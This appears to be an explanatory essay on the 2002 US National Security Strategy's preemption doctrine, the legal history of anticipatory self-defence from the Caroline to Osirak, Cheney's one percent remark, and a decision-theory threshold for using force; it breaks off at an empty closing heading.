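# The 2002 US National Security Strategy and the evidence needed to strike first

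## When could a state lawfully strike first before 2002?

On 20 September 2002 President George W. Bush sent Congress *The National Security Strategy of the United States* (the Strategy). Much of it dealt with alliances, economic growth and the spread of democracy, but it became famous for a claim about self-defence. Most lawyers already accepted that a state could defend itself against an attack that was about to happen. The Bush administration argued that this right was too narrow for an age of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Six months later the United States and its partners invaded Iraq. *Preemption in the 21st Century* (Williams, Lyons and Neuwirth, 2004) noted that many commentators saw the invasion as the doctrine's first use against a state.

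Writers on the law of nations considered when one may strike first, and on what evidence, centuries before the Strategy. Eckert and Mofidi quote two of them in *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* (2004). In the seventeenth century, Samuel von Pufendorf allowed a person to strike first once it was "quite clear" that someone else was planning an attack, provided there was no hope that a friendly warning would change the attacker's mind. In the eighteenth, Emer de Vattel gave nations a similar right but told them not to attack "upon vague and uncertain suspicions", since a nation that did so might become the aggressor.

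### The Caroline

The rule that lawyers quote most often comes from a raid on an American steamboat, the Caroline. On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia acting under British authority crossed the Niagara River to the American shore, set fire to the boat and let the current carry it over Niagara Falls. American sympathisers had been using it to take arms and supplies to rebels against the colonial government in Canada. Probably one American died. The quarrel lasted for years and several times brought Britain and the United States near to war, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018), a review of a book by the legal scholar Craig Forcese.

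Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in April 1841 in a letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. Webster wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the militia had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive" once across the border. Kearley observes in *Raising the Caroline* that lawyers now commonly treat the letter as the general statement of when a state may use force to defend itself.

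*A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), a lecture handout, reproduces the rest of the passage at length. This part gets less attention but bears more directly on evidence. Webster put the burden of proof on the government that had used force. Britain had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, that the militia could not have waited for daylight, that they had no chance to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. Webster did not believe Britain could show any of this. Lord Ashburton, the envoy who came to settle the dispute, accepted the test in 1842, and the two men agreed to differ about the facts.

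The test became the classic authority on striking first, but it grew out of a dispute over how to respond to an attack that had already begun. Weeks before the raid, the insurgents, many of them Americans, had occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland and shipping on the river from there. Forcese sees the raid as an attempt to weaken an attack already under way, and Waxman agrees, admitting to past errors in describing the case. Lawyers kept using the test anyway. After the Second World War, the military tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo both cited it, and the Nuremberg judges applied it in rejecting the defence that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

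### The Charter and five disputed words

The United Nations Charter of 1945 added a general prohibition on force to this older customary law, which is law that grows out of the practice of states. Article 2(4) bars members from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence".

The Charter leaves two ways to use force lawfully. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Security Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists and take military action against it. The Council can therefore authorize a war against a distant danger if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. A state acting without the Council's approval must rely on Article 51, which preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions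 to the Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

Lawyers have argued ever since about the words "if an armed attack occurs". Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, three leading international lawyers of the last century, read them literally and concluded that a state has no right of self-defence until an attack occurs. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) sets out the policy reasons for this reading. Requiring an actual attack gives a clear test, whereas any earlier threshold requires judgment. A state that may not make that judgment alone has to take its fears to the Security Council. Allowing earlier action also risks escalation, because if two rivals may each lawfully strike first, each has a reason to strike before the other.

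Their opponents emphasized the word "inherent" in Article 51. They read the article as preserving a right that states already had, which included the Caroline rule. Humphrey Waldock, who later became President of the International Court of Justice, argued early in the nuclear age that making a defender wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow would be a "travesty" of the Charter's purpose.

In practice the two camps disagreed less than this suggests. Even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes respond to offensive operations that have not yet resulted in an attack. Deeks judges that the strict reading and the opposite position, a right to act alone against remote threats, are both now minority views. Most support is for anticipatory self-defence, the legal claim that a state may defend itself before it is hit. Its supporters require the attack to be imminent, meaning close at hand.

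### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means using force against an attack that is about to happen. Prevention, or preventive war, means using force against a danger that may arise later. Writers use these terms inconsistently, and the Strategy applied "preemption" to much that scholars would call prevention. Deeks prefers to add a middle category for force against a specific course of action that the victim expects will soon turn into an attack.

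The difference depends on certainty as well as time. Deeks writes that at the imminent end of the scale, a state must be virtually certain that an attack is coming and of its time, place and attacker, while at the preventive end it need not be certain about any of these. Deeks also counts force as preventive when a state reacts to threatening behaviour without credible evidence that the other side has the capacity and intent to attack. A war can therefore be preventive because this evidence is missing, even if the government that starts it describes the danger as urgent.

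Three cases show where the line ran before 2002:

- In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. A number of scholars regard this as a classic case of lawful anticipation, and Israel met little criticism at the UN.
- In October 1962 the US Navy stopped shipments of offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The quarantine lay nearer to prevention, since Washington did not claim that a launch was about to happen, but it was also a much milder use of force than bombing the missile sites, and the Kennedy administration rested its legal case on a vote of the Organization of American States, leaving Article 51 aside.
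- On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, to keep Iraq from making nuclear weapons. This was prevention, and governments condemned it as such.

### Capability, intent, timing and remedy

The Osirak case is useful because governments argued over the evidence in public. Anyone claiming a threat has to address whether the adversary can attack, whether it intends to, when it would do so, and whether force is the only remedy. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, described the traditional law in similar terms in a November 2002 memorandum, which Williams and colleagues summarise. According to Taft, the law required a credible, imminent threat and the exhaustion of peaceful remedies, and credibility depended on the adversary's capacity and intent.

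Sigvard Eklund gave the main evidence on Iraq's capability. He headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Eklund told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that inspectors had last visited in January, had accounted for all the fuel and had found no breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq could have used the reactor to make perhaps eight kilograms of plutonium a year, but only by surrounding the core with natural or depleted uranium, which an inspector would have seen.

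Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, relied on a memorandum in which three French scientists concluded that Iraq already had enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and could produce enough plutonium for another each year. They also pointed out that inspectors came only three or four times a year, gave notice, and could examine only what Iraq had declared. Neither side disputed the inspectors' findings, but they disagreed about what Iraq could do between visits.

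Intent was even harder to establish, and Blum had to infer it from what Iraq bought and what its leaders said. Iraq was rich in oil, yet it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when a less dangerous kind was on offer. It had acquired equipment for separating plutonium and was stockpiling uranium, though it had no power reactors to use it in. It considered itself at war with Israel, and its leaders had called for Israel's liquidation. This was serious evidence, and Blum could also quote an official at the IAEA's headquarters who had told the *New York Times* that many people at the agency thought Iraq probably had nuclear weapons in mind "one day". France, which had supplied the reactor, maintained that it was only for research.

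The problem with Israel's case was that the threat was not imminent. By Blum's own account, the reactor would have needed one to two years to produce enough plutonium for a single bomb, and possessing a bomb is still some way from using it. Four days earlier, at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Spain's representative had called the raid preventive action against "some future, hypothetical threat". Uganda's representative applied Webster's test and argued that Israel could not claim it had "no moment for deliberation", because it had planned and rehearsed the operation for months. The rehearsals are weaker evidence than Uganda suggested, since any competent air force prepares for emergencies, but they do show that Israel had months to try something else.

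Several governments made this point. Japan thought that Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, said that Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means. Blum replied that the inspection system was too weak to rely on. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, noted the IAEA's testimony that its safeguards had worked satisfactorily in Iraq, and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour (UN Security Council voting record, 1981).

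When a government sees an army gathering on its border, the troops and aircraft are themselves the capability to attack. Moving them is expensive and disruptive, so it is fair evidence of intent. Few states can keep an army on that footing for long, so any attack will come soon. A visible mobilisation is therefore evidence of capability, intent and timing together, and the government has only to judge whether anything short of force would work. The National Security Strategy acknowledged this connection when it said that jurists had most often looked for a "visible mobilization" of forces preparing to attack.

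So imminence was a test of evidence as well as a limit on when a state could act. Matthew Waxman, in a passage that Deeks quotes, argues that waiting until a specific attack is about to occur makes mistakes less likely, because the adversary's true intentions are more likely to be clear by then. He adds that waiting also pushes the defender to exhaust peaceful means first. An attack that has already happened is even better evidence. Deeks points out that even then the victim is predicting, since force is necessary only if the attacker can and will strike again, but the attacker has by then shown that it is willing to attack.

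The test could fail because governments sometimes mass troops as a bluff or because they fear an attack themselves. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack in 1967. But other states could see the massed troops and judge the threat for themselves, which they could not easily do with the contents of an Iraqi laboratory.

The law may not have required a mobilisation at all. Webster's formula does not contain the word "imminent"; Britain had to show necessity. *Through the Looking Glass, Again*, a 2026 Lieber Institute essay, argues that the whole subject should be understood in terms of necessity. If that is right, a concealed weapon might make a strike necessary even if no army had mobilised. Blum had made a similar argument to the Council in 1981, saying it was absurd to hold a state facing nuclear destruction to a rule from the age of steamboats. He cited a 1963 article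 by Myres McDougal of Yale Law School, who had written about the Cuban quarantine and thought that a strict reading of the Charter would turn threatened states into "sitting ducks".

The argument is strong, but the threat is harder to prove without a mobilisation to observe. A government has to establish capability, intent and timing separately, largely by inference and often from intelligence that it will not show to anyone else. Ireland's representative told the UN Security Council that it was "deeply worrying" to hear Israel claim a right to act in the same way again. Israel was not alone in its interest in preventive force. Steinberg (2005) points out in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* that the history of such force predates the Bush administration, as do disputes over its legality. When Kirkpatrick explained the American vote in 1981, she objected that Israel had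 not exhausted diplomacy, but she did not mention imminence.

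## What did the Strategy and Cheney's one percent remark claim?

American law requires the president to send Congress a report on national security strategy every year. These reports usually attract little notice, but the 2002 one attracted a great deal. Keller and Mitchell recount in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication* that Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, asked Richard Haass of the State Department for a first draft, then had Philip Zelikow, a professor at the University of Virginia, and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, revise it. Bush wanted plain English that "the boys in Lubbock", a city in Texas, could read. The twenty-nine-page report is clear about who America's enemies are and why it may have to strike them first, but much less clear about how much the government must know before it does so.

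### The West Point speech

Bush had already made most of the argument on 1 June 2002, in a speech to the graduating class of the US Military Academy. In *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002), he said that enemies once needed great armies and industries to endanger the United States, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001, by the terrorist group al-Qaeda, had cost a few hundred thousand dollars, much less than a tank.

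For much of the twentieth century, the United States had relied on deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening massive retaliation) and containment (keeping a hostile state from extending its power). Bush argued that deterrence meant nothing against terrorist networks "with no nation or citizens to defend", and that containment would fail against "unbalanced dictators" who could put WMD on missiles or secretly give them to terrorist allies. He allowed that the old strategies still applied "in some cases", but concluded, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

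Few reporters saw the importance of Bush's speech. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech*, the *Washington Post* ran one story on it, but four front-page stories on a separate televised address by the president. A senior White House aide summed up the speech in one word, "Preemption".

The idea of striking first was older than the speech. In *Preemptive Action*, Elaine Bunn of the National Defense University finds the administration's first explicit mention of it in a Pentagon review of 30 September 2001. Keller and Mitchell trace it back much further, to documents that include a Pentagon planning draft of 1992 and a think-tank report of 2000. All of these documents recommended striking first and suggested Iraq as the main target, and several of the people who wrote them later took posts under Bush. Rice presented the Strategy as a response to 11 September, but some of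 the officials who carried it out had decided years before, on other evidence, that the United States should strike first.

### The argument of Chapter V

The case for striking first is in the Strategy's fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. The drafters concede early on that none of the new enemies can match the destructive power of the Soviet Union. They argue that these enemies are nevertheless more likely to use WMD against the United States. From there the reasoning runs as follows:

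1. Threats of retaliation may not stop rogue states or terrorists. Terrorists seek martyrdom and have no state to lose. The leaders of rogue states are readier to gamble with their people's lives, and for them WMD are "weapons of choice", where the Cold War powers saw a last resort.
2. Such weapons can be "easily concealed, delivered covertly, and used without warning".
3. Lawyers used to accept a first strike against an imminent attack, and most often looked for a visible mobilisation as the sign of one. An enemy with hidden weapons need not mobilise.
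4. The United States must therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives" of its present enemies.
5. The greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing and the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy will attack.

The Strategy says traditional deterrence "will not work" against terrorists, but is only "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states. It defines rogue states as those that brutalise their own people, ignore international law, sponsor terrorism, are determined to get WMD and hate the United States. It names only Iraq and North Korea. Bunn notes that it leaves out Iran, which Bush had included in his "axis of evil" that January.

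The Strategy extends the stronger claim to states by linking them to terrorists in one sentence, which says that the overlap between states that sponsor terror and states that pursue WMD "compels us to action". The fear is that a government too cautious to attack the United States openly might give a weapon to terrorists and hope that nobody would trace it. This could happen, but the chapter contains no evidence that any government had done it or planned to. Its evidence concerns states acquiring weapons, such as the proof found at the time of the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had sought nuclear and biological weapons as well as chemical ones. An early Wilson Center analysis of the new policy called the assumption about transfers contentious. It also noted that force against terrorists bent on mass killing had wide international support, while force against a state for breaking non-proliferation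 rules did not.

The chapter also raises a different and more plausible fear, that a rogue state might invade a neighbour and threaten to retaliate with WMD if the United States came to help. The state could do this without ever firing the weapons. The test of imminence fits this danger badly, because an attack on the United States may never come.

The Strategy was right about mobilisation, since a hidden laboratory gives no signal comparable to an army on the border. Bunn adds in its favour that as an enemy gets closer to using its weapons, a strike becomes easier to justify politically but less likely to work, because the enemy will probably have dispersed or buried the targets by then. A government that waits for the best evidence may therefore lose the chance to strike effectively.

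The Strategy is less clear about what should replace the missing signal. Governments traditionally had to prove an adversary's capability, intent and timing. By tying imminence to "capabilities and objectives", the Strategy kept the first two requirements and gave up most of the third. It does not specify how sure a government must be about capability and intent. A careful reader could conclude that the government must be very sure, since it no longer has troop movements to go by, while a less careful reader could conclude from the sentence about greater threats that it need not be.

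The meaning of that sentence depends on the word "threat". If a great threat is one that is both likely and terrible, hardly anyone would deny that it strengthens the case for acting. But if a great threat is simply one that would do enormous harm, the sentence means that a government needs less evidence the more harm the feared weapon could do. The chapter supports both readings, because it mentions the greater likelihood that the new enemies will use WMD and also lists "the magnitude of potential harm" as a reason for no longer waiting to be attacked.

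The term "weapons of mass destruction" makes this problem worse because it covers both nuclear weapons and chemical weapons, which kill on a far smaller scale. Keller and Mitchell describe how administration officials later spoke of mushroom clouds while citing evidence of possible Iraqi work on chemical weapons. The Strategy's argument bases the size of the harm on the most destructive weapons in the category, but a government could use evidence about the least destructive ones to conclude that a threat exists.

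The Strategy's admission of uncertainty about the "time and place" of an attack can also imply doubt about whether it will happen. Police can have strong evidence that a gang is about to rob a bank without knowing which bank or what day. But if they cannot say whether the robbery will come this week or in ten years, they cannot be confident that it will come at all. Bush went further in his covering letter than the chapter did, writing that the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", when they might still stop developing.

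### The limits

The Strategy does set limits on preemption. It says the United States "will not use force in all cases to preempt emerging threats", and that other nations should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". It also says the United States will proceed deliberately, weigh the consequences, and act only to remove "a specific threat", with clear reasons and measured force. The chapter devotes at least as much space to other measures, including export controls, diplomacy, missile defence and a Group of Eight commitment of up to $20 billion to stop the spread of weapons and materials.

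One of these promises bears directly on evidence. To support preemption, the government would "build better, more integrated intelligence capabilities" and work with allies to form a common assessment of the most dangerous threats. The policy required intelligence good enough to replace visible mobilisation as evidence of a threat. The promise was sensible, but it was also an admission that the administration had announced the policy before it had that intelligence.

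Ten days after the Strategy went to Congress, Rice added firmer conditions in a New York lecture, which the White House released as *Dr. Condoleezza Rice Discusses President's National Security Strategy* (2002). She argued that new technology required new thinking about when a threat becomes imminent, but that the number of cases that might justify preemption would "always be small". She said a government must first exhaust other means, including diplomacy, the danger must be severe, and "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action".

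The last condition is the closest any official came in 2002 to a standard of proof. Applying Rice's test requires an estimate of the chance that the threat is real, because a risk depends on how likely a harm is as well as how large. She did not say how good the estimate had to be. She also borrowed an analogy from George Shultz, a former secretary of state, who had written that a man with a rattlesnake in his yard does not wait for it to strike. The man in the analogy can see the snake, but the difficult cases are those in which a threat has only been reported or is known to have existed in the past.

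Rice cited two precedents, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Korean crisis of 1994, and the United States did not strike first in either. In 1994, when North Korea threatened to remove fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, American officials considered bombing the site. According to Bunn, they were confident that the bombs would destroy it but recognised that North Korea might respond with a devastating attack on the South, and they negotiated instead. Bunn lists other occasions when American officials considered striking first, against the Soviet Union's early nuclear force and later against China's, but held back. The Strategy's claim that the United States had "long maintained the option" was therefore fair. Bunn thought it was new to discuss the option openly and raise it to something like a doctrine.

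Bunn also thought the drafters were sensible to avoid rigid criteria but too reticent about the general conditions for using force. They wrote of countering "a sufficient threat" without defining the phrase. Bunn quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who used the same phrase in 1977 and defined it as a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A government can be asked to show evidence of the first two. The Strategy contains no such list, and a White House paper on WMD that December promised preemptive measures only "in appropriate cases".

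### Reactions in 2002

Within five days of the Strategy's publication, Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended it in *The New National Security Strategy* (Spencer, 2002). He argued that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who sheltered him, could have expected the United States to respond to the attacks of 11 September, and that this had not stopped them. He also argued that modern communications and technology had shortened the time between the first sign of a threat and an attack, and that a credible threat of preemption might itself deter a government from seeking WMD.

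The Taliban is a fair example, since the regime did lose power by harbouring terrorists, but it is less relevant to a government that might launch an attack itself. Spencer's account of the law is weaker. He defended preemption as a long-recognised right to act against "imminent threats", then quoted Bush's promise to act against threats that were not yet fully formed, as if the two were the same. He also assumed that the evidence would be good. He wrote that a president who acted "on sound information" that Americans were about to be attacked would save lives, which few critics of the Strategy would have disputed.

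The most careful early criticism of the Strategy came that December from three scholars at the Brookings Institution, James Steinberg, Michael O'Hanlon and Susan Rice (no relation to Condoleezza Rice). In *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (2002), they accepted much of it. They thought preventive force against known terrorist groups was fairly uncontroversial, because a group's past attacks and declarations could take the place of evidence that an attack was imminent. They also agreed that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, was too dangerous to be allowed nuclear weapons. But they argued that the United States did not need a new doctrine to insist that Iraq disarm, because the Security Council had already ordered it to.

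Steinberg and colleagues objected to how the Strategy treated states. Even brutal rulers usually want to stay alive and in power, and Condoleezza Rice had made the same point in a 2000 article. She wrote that rogue regimes were "living on borrowed time, so there need be no sense of panic", because any use of WMD would bring "national obliteration". The attacks of 2001 gave her good reason to reconsider the threat from terrorists, but they were much weaker evidence about whether governments could be deterred. Steinberg and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Saddam would risk his survival by arming a group he could not control, though they did not rule it out. They also complained that the Strategy did not separate destroying dangerous weapons from overthrowing dangerous governments, since a ruler who expects to lose everything has the least reason to hold back his weapons.

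They also worried that other countries would imitate the policy. India had come close to attacking Pakistan that spring, and Jaswant Singh, its finance minister and a former foreign minister, had welcomed the new American emphasis on preemption. Russia was threatening Georgia over Chechen fighters. They conceded that no country would start a war merely because of an American strategy paper, but thought that one that already wanted a war would find the paper a useful justification, and that American diplomats would find it harder to urge that country to wait.

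Within the government, lawyers still described the older rule, as William Taft did in his memorandum two months after the Strategy.

### The briefing on the Pakistani scientists

None of these writers in 2002 discussed the one percent remark. Vice President Dick Cheney had made it in private ten months before the Strategy appeared, and it became famous only in 2006, when the journalist Ron Suskind published it.

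In the autumn of 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was investigating a Pakistani charity called Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN). Its founder, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had been a director of nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. George Tenet, who then headed the CIA, describes the investigation in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). A foreign intelligence service reported that Mahmood and a colleague had met bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan in August 2001 and discussed around a campfire how to build a nuclear device. The head of Libya's intelligence service told the CIA that UTN had tried to sell his country a nuclear weapon. Pakistan questioned the men but treated them respectfully and let them go home each evening, and they admitted nothing.

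In late November Tenet took the matter to the White House. According to *The One Percent Doctrine* (Suskind, 2006), Cheney first said that the government did not yet know how to deal with "a low-probability, high-impact event like this". At the end of the briefing, he said that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to make a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the issue was the response, "not about our analysis, or finding a preponderance of evidence".

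Tenet remembers the exchange differently. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst, whom Tenet calls Kevin K., replied that by a traditional assessment it probably did not, "but I can't assure you they don't". Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance that it did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

The core of the remark is therefore fairly certain, because Tenet was in the room, wrote under his own name and had no obvious reason to confirm a quotation he thought people had misused. The exact wording is uncertain. Suskind narrates the scene without naming his source, and both books appeared more than four years after the event. They also disagree about who was present. Tenet puts the president at the briefing, while Suskind mentions only Cheney and Rice among the senior officials. The two accounts may also not be independent. The Washington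 Monthly's review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, described Suskind's book as the story of those years from the point of view of Tenet and other senior CIA managers. When The American Prospect asked Suskind in 2006 whether his sympathies lay with Tenet, he replied that he had no personal allegiance to anyone at the agency.

The wording of Suskind's and Tenet's versions affects what the remark means. In Tenet's, to "pursue" a report as if it were true means to investigate it, as a detective would a promising lead. In Suskind's, to "treat it as a certainty" could mean the same, or it could mean going to war. Only Suskind's version includes the sentence setting aside analysis and evidence, which did most to make the remark notorious.

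Both men agree that the government then sent Tenet to Pakistan. He told President Pervez Musharraf about the campfire meeting and asked for a tougher investigation and a full inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material. Musharraf was doubtful because his own experts had assured him that "men hiding in caves" could not obtain a nuclear weapon, but he agreed. American specialists joined the questioning and gave the suspects polygraph tests. Mahmood now confirmed the meeting and supplied a rough, hand-drawn bomb design that he had shared with al-Qaeda's leaders. He said he had told bin Laden that getting the nuclear material was the hardest part, and bin Laden had asked, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood did not know whether the question was hypothetical.

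The CIA and its partners followed the leads for several months. Tenet concludes that they had apparently disrupted UTN in the early stages of its dealings with al-Qaeda, and he does not report that they found a weapon. In this episode, the one percent standard looks reasonable. The suspicion was specific and partly true. Acting on it required a flight and some detective work, and somewhat strained relations with Pakistan. If the report had been false, the government could have stopped looking.

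### Was it ever a general policy?

Suskind wrote that Cheney's sentence became "a standard of action" that shaped the administration's decisions for years. In the same passage, he broadens Cheney's claim. Cheney had spoken of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon. Suskind restates this as a one percent chance of "the unimaginable coming due", and then as a one percent chance of terrorists getting any weapon of mass destruction. He went further in speaking to The American Prospect, saying that the rule made "mere suspicion" the standard for using America's "awesome powers". The quotation from Cheney does not show that he believed all of this, though he may have.

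Tenet rejects the broad reading of Cheney's remark. He is convinced that Cheney did not mean that officials should ignore contrary evidence or treat every threat to national security this way. But he also writes that Cheney was "absolutely right" about WMD in terrorist hands, that conventional risk assessments no longer applied to them, and that the government had to "rule out any possibility" of terrorists obtaining them, which is a stricter standard than one percent.

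The Washington Monthly's reviewer admired Suskind's book but objected that the Bush administration had "obviously not reacted to every one-percent threat as if it were a certainty". For example, North Korea may have had one or two nuclear weapons for a decade, sold missiles widely and admitted in 2002 to a secret weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. Pakistan had a nuclear arsenal and the scientists who had met bin Laden, and the administration responded by sending Tenet there. President Vladimir Putin told Bush that he could not vouch for the security of Russia's nuclear material before he took office. Later the CIA received what Tenet calls reliable reports that al-Qaeda was negotiating to buy three Russian nuclear devices. The administration responded with telephone calls and a delegation to Moscow.

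Suspicion of this sort did lead to action, though most of it resembled Tenet's trip to Islamabad. When foreign services passed on unconfirmed rumours that a small nuclear device was on its way to New York, the Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors to the city. Officials seem to have applied something like a one percent rule when deciding whether to investigate, and other standards, including the likely consequences of a war, when considering force.

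The reviewer drew a different and more worrying lesson. Almost anything has a one percent chance of happening. A government that consistently acted on such chances would be paralysed by the number of them, so it has to choose among them, and the rule gives it no help in choosing. But officials could use the rule to answer any analyst who objected that a particular threat was unlikely. On this reading, the one percent doctrine was a justification for ignoring unwelcome analysis, so one would expect the administration to apply it selectively, as it did.

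That interpretation is hard to test, because an official who wants to ignore an analyst can do so without a doctrine. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the remark was a way of reasoning that at least one very powerful official found persuasive, not a general rule of American policy. He used it in a case where it led to sensible action, and he could use it again where the action was a war. By Suskind's account he did, over the possibility that Saddam might develop a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists.

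### Joining the two

The Strategy and the remark deal with different kinds of ignorance. In the Strategy's sentence about time and place, the enemy exists and intends to attack, but the government does not know when or where. In Cheney's remark, the government does not know whether there is a threat. The two also permitted different actions, since the Strategy was about military force and the remark, when Cheney made it, led to an investigation.

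Someone who accepts both the Strategy and Cheney's remark can combine the Strategy's case for using force with Cheney's one percent threshold. John Judis of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, believes that the administration did this over Iraq. His *Panic Attack* (2006) argues that the one percent doctrine, together with the claim that Saddam was a madman, was used to justify a war against something that Iraq "might conceivably do". He compares this to a philosopher's doubt about whether the world is real, which nobody can refute or live by. The comparison is unfair to Cheney in one respect, because a one percent chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda is far more than a philosopher's possibility, and people sensibly take precautions against much smaller risks. Whether a war can count as a sensible precaution depends on its costs, which have to be calculated separately.

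Traditionally, a government had to show four things before striking first: capability, intent, timing and the lack of any remedy short of force. The Strategy relaxed the requirement that the attack be close, and Cheney's remark relaxed the requirement to show capability. The remark did not change the requirement to show intent, because two months after 11 September nobody doubted that al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans. If the same reasoning is applied to a government, it is also uncertain whether that government would attack the United States or give a weapon to people who would. Under the combined rule, a small chance of either is enough, so the United States would have to prove only that force is the last resort.

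A threat can meet Cheney's one percent standard even if each step leading to it is unlikely. In an invented example, an analyst estimates a one in five chance that a state has a hidden nuclear programme, a one in five chance that such a programme would produce a bomb, and a one in four chance that the state would then give the bomb to terrorists. Multiplied together, these chances come to one percent, so by Cheney's standard the government should respond as if the terrorists were certain to get the bomb.

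New evidence may do little to remove the suspicion if weapons are easy to hide, as the Strategy says, because a search that finds nothing then shows less. Such a search should still lower the estimated chance that the enemy has weapons somewhat, and a long and thorough one should lower it a lot. But the estimate has to fall below one percent before the decision changes, and few searches of a large country could achieve that. The analyst who briefed Cheney had this difficulty with al-Qaeda. He thought the group probably had no weapon, but he could not promise it. Tenet describes the months of work that followed as an effort "to prove a negative, as best as one can do so".

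Daniel Webster had placed the burden of proof on the government that used force. The combined rule places it on the suspected government, which must show that it has no weapon and does not intend to get one. An innocent government may be unable to prove this, or may be too frightened to try. Steinberg and colleagues warned that open talk of preemption would encourage America's enemies to hide whatever the United States might want to strike. If they are right, the policy reduces the evidence available to the people who apply it, and they will find it hard to tell whether a government is being secretive because it is guilty or because it fears attack.

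Rice's condition in October 2002, that the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action, ought to have prevented much of this. Under that condition, a weak suspicion will rarely justify a war, because the low probability of the threat reduces the risk of waiting. But a government that treats a one percent chance as a certainty multiplies its estimate of the risk of waiting by a hundred, while it counts the risks of the war at their ordinary value or ignores them.

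## When does a small chance of catastrophe justify a costly response?

Rice's condition, that the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action, requires a comparison of the two. The basic method in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability and compare the resulting expected losses across the available choices. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) apply this method to an attack with WMD. If the chance of an attack is one percent a year and it would kill 500,000 people, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year. That is more than died on 11 September 2001, so an unlikely event can deserve a great deal of attention.

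To decide whether to use force, a government needs more than the expected loss. Let:

- p be the probability that the threat is real;
- L be the loss if it is real and nobody stops it;
- s be the chance that force would avert that loss;
- C be the cost of using force.

Force averts an expected loss of p × s × L. It costs C whether or not the threat was real. A government that wants to do the least harm should therefore use force only if:

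p × s × L > C

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the threshold probability, above which using force should do less harm than holding back:

p > C / (s × L)

The probability of catastrophe needed to justify force falls as the feared loss grows, if all else stays the same. This supports the Strategy's claim that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting. The required probability also rises with the harm and expense of using force, so no single threshold, such as one percent, can be right for every threat and response.

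### A worked example

Suppose a government fears an attack that would kill 500,000 people. Using force would have an 80 percent chance of preventing the attack, but the fighting would kill 10,000. Then s × L is 400,000 deaths, and the threshold probability is 10,000 divided by 400,000, or 2.5 percent.

If the chance that the threat is real is one percent, using force prevents 4,000 expected deaths but causes 10,000, so the government should hold back. An official who treated the threat as certain would expect force to save 400,000 lives, forty times the number it would kill, and would strike.

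With these figures, treating a one percent chance as a certainty leads to mistakes only about responses whose harm is equivalent to between 4,000 and 400,000 deaths. A response that does less harm is worth taking even at one percent, and one that does more is not worth taking even if the attack is certain. A war is likely to fall within that range, but sending Tenet to Pakistan did not. If the harm from that trip was as bad as ten deaths, and it had only a one in ten chance of stopping such an attack, it was justified at any probability above 0.02 percent, a fiftieth of Cheney's figure.

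The threshold moves a long way when the figures change:

| Change to the example | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% |
| The attack would kill 5 million people | 0.25% |
| Force has a 40 percent chance of working | 5% |
| The war would kill 100,000 people | 25% |
| The attack would kill 5,000 people | 250% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that force would do more harm than good even if the threat were certain. The same war can therefore be worth fighting over a small chance of a nuclear attack but not over a certain chemical attack, although the Strategy called both kinds of weapons "weapons of mass destruction."

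### The case for acting on low probabilities

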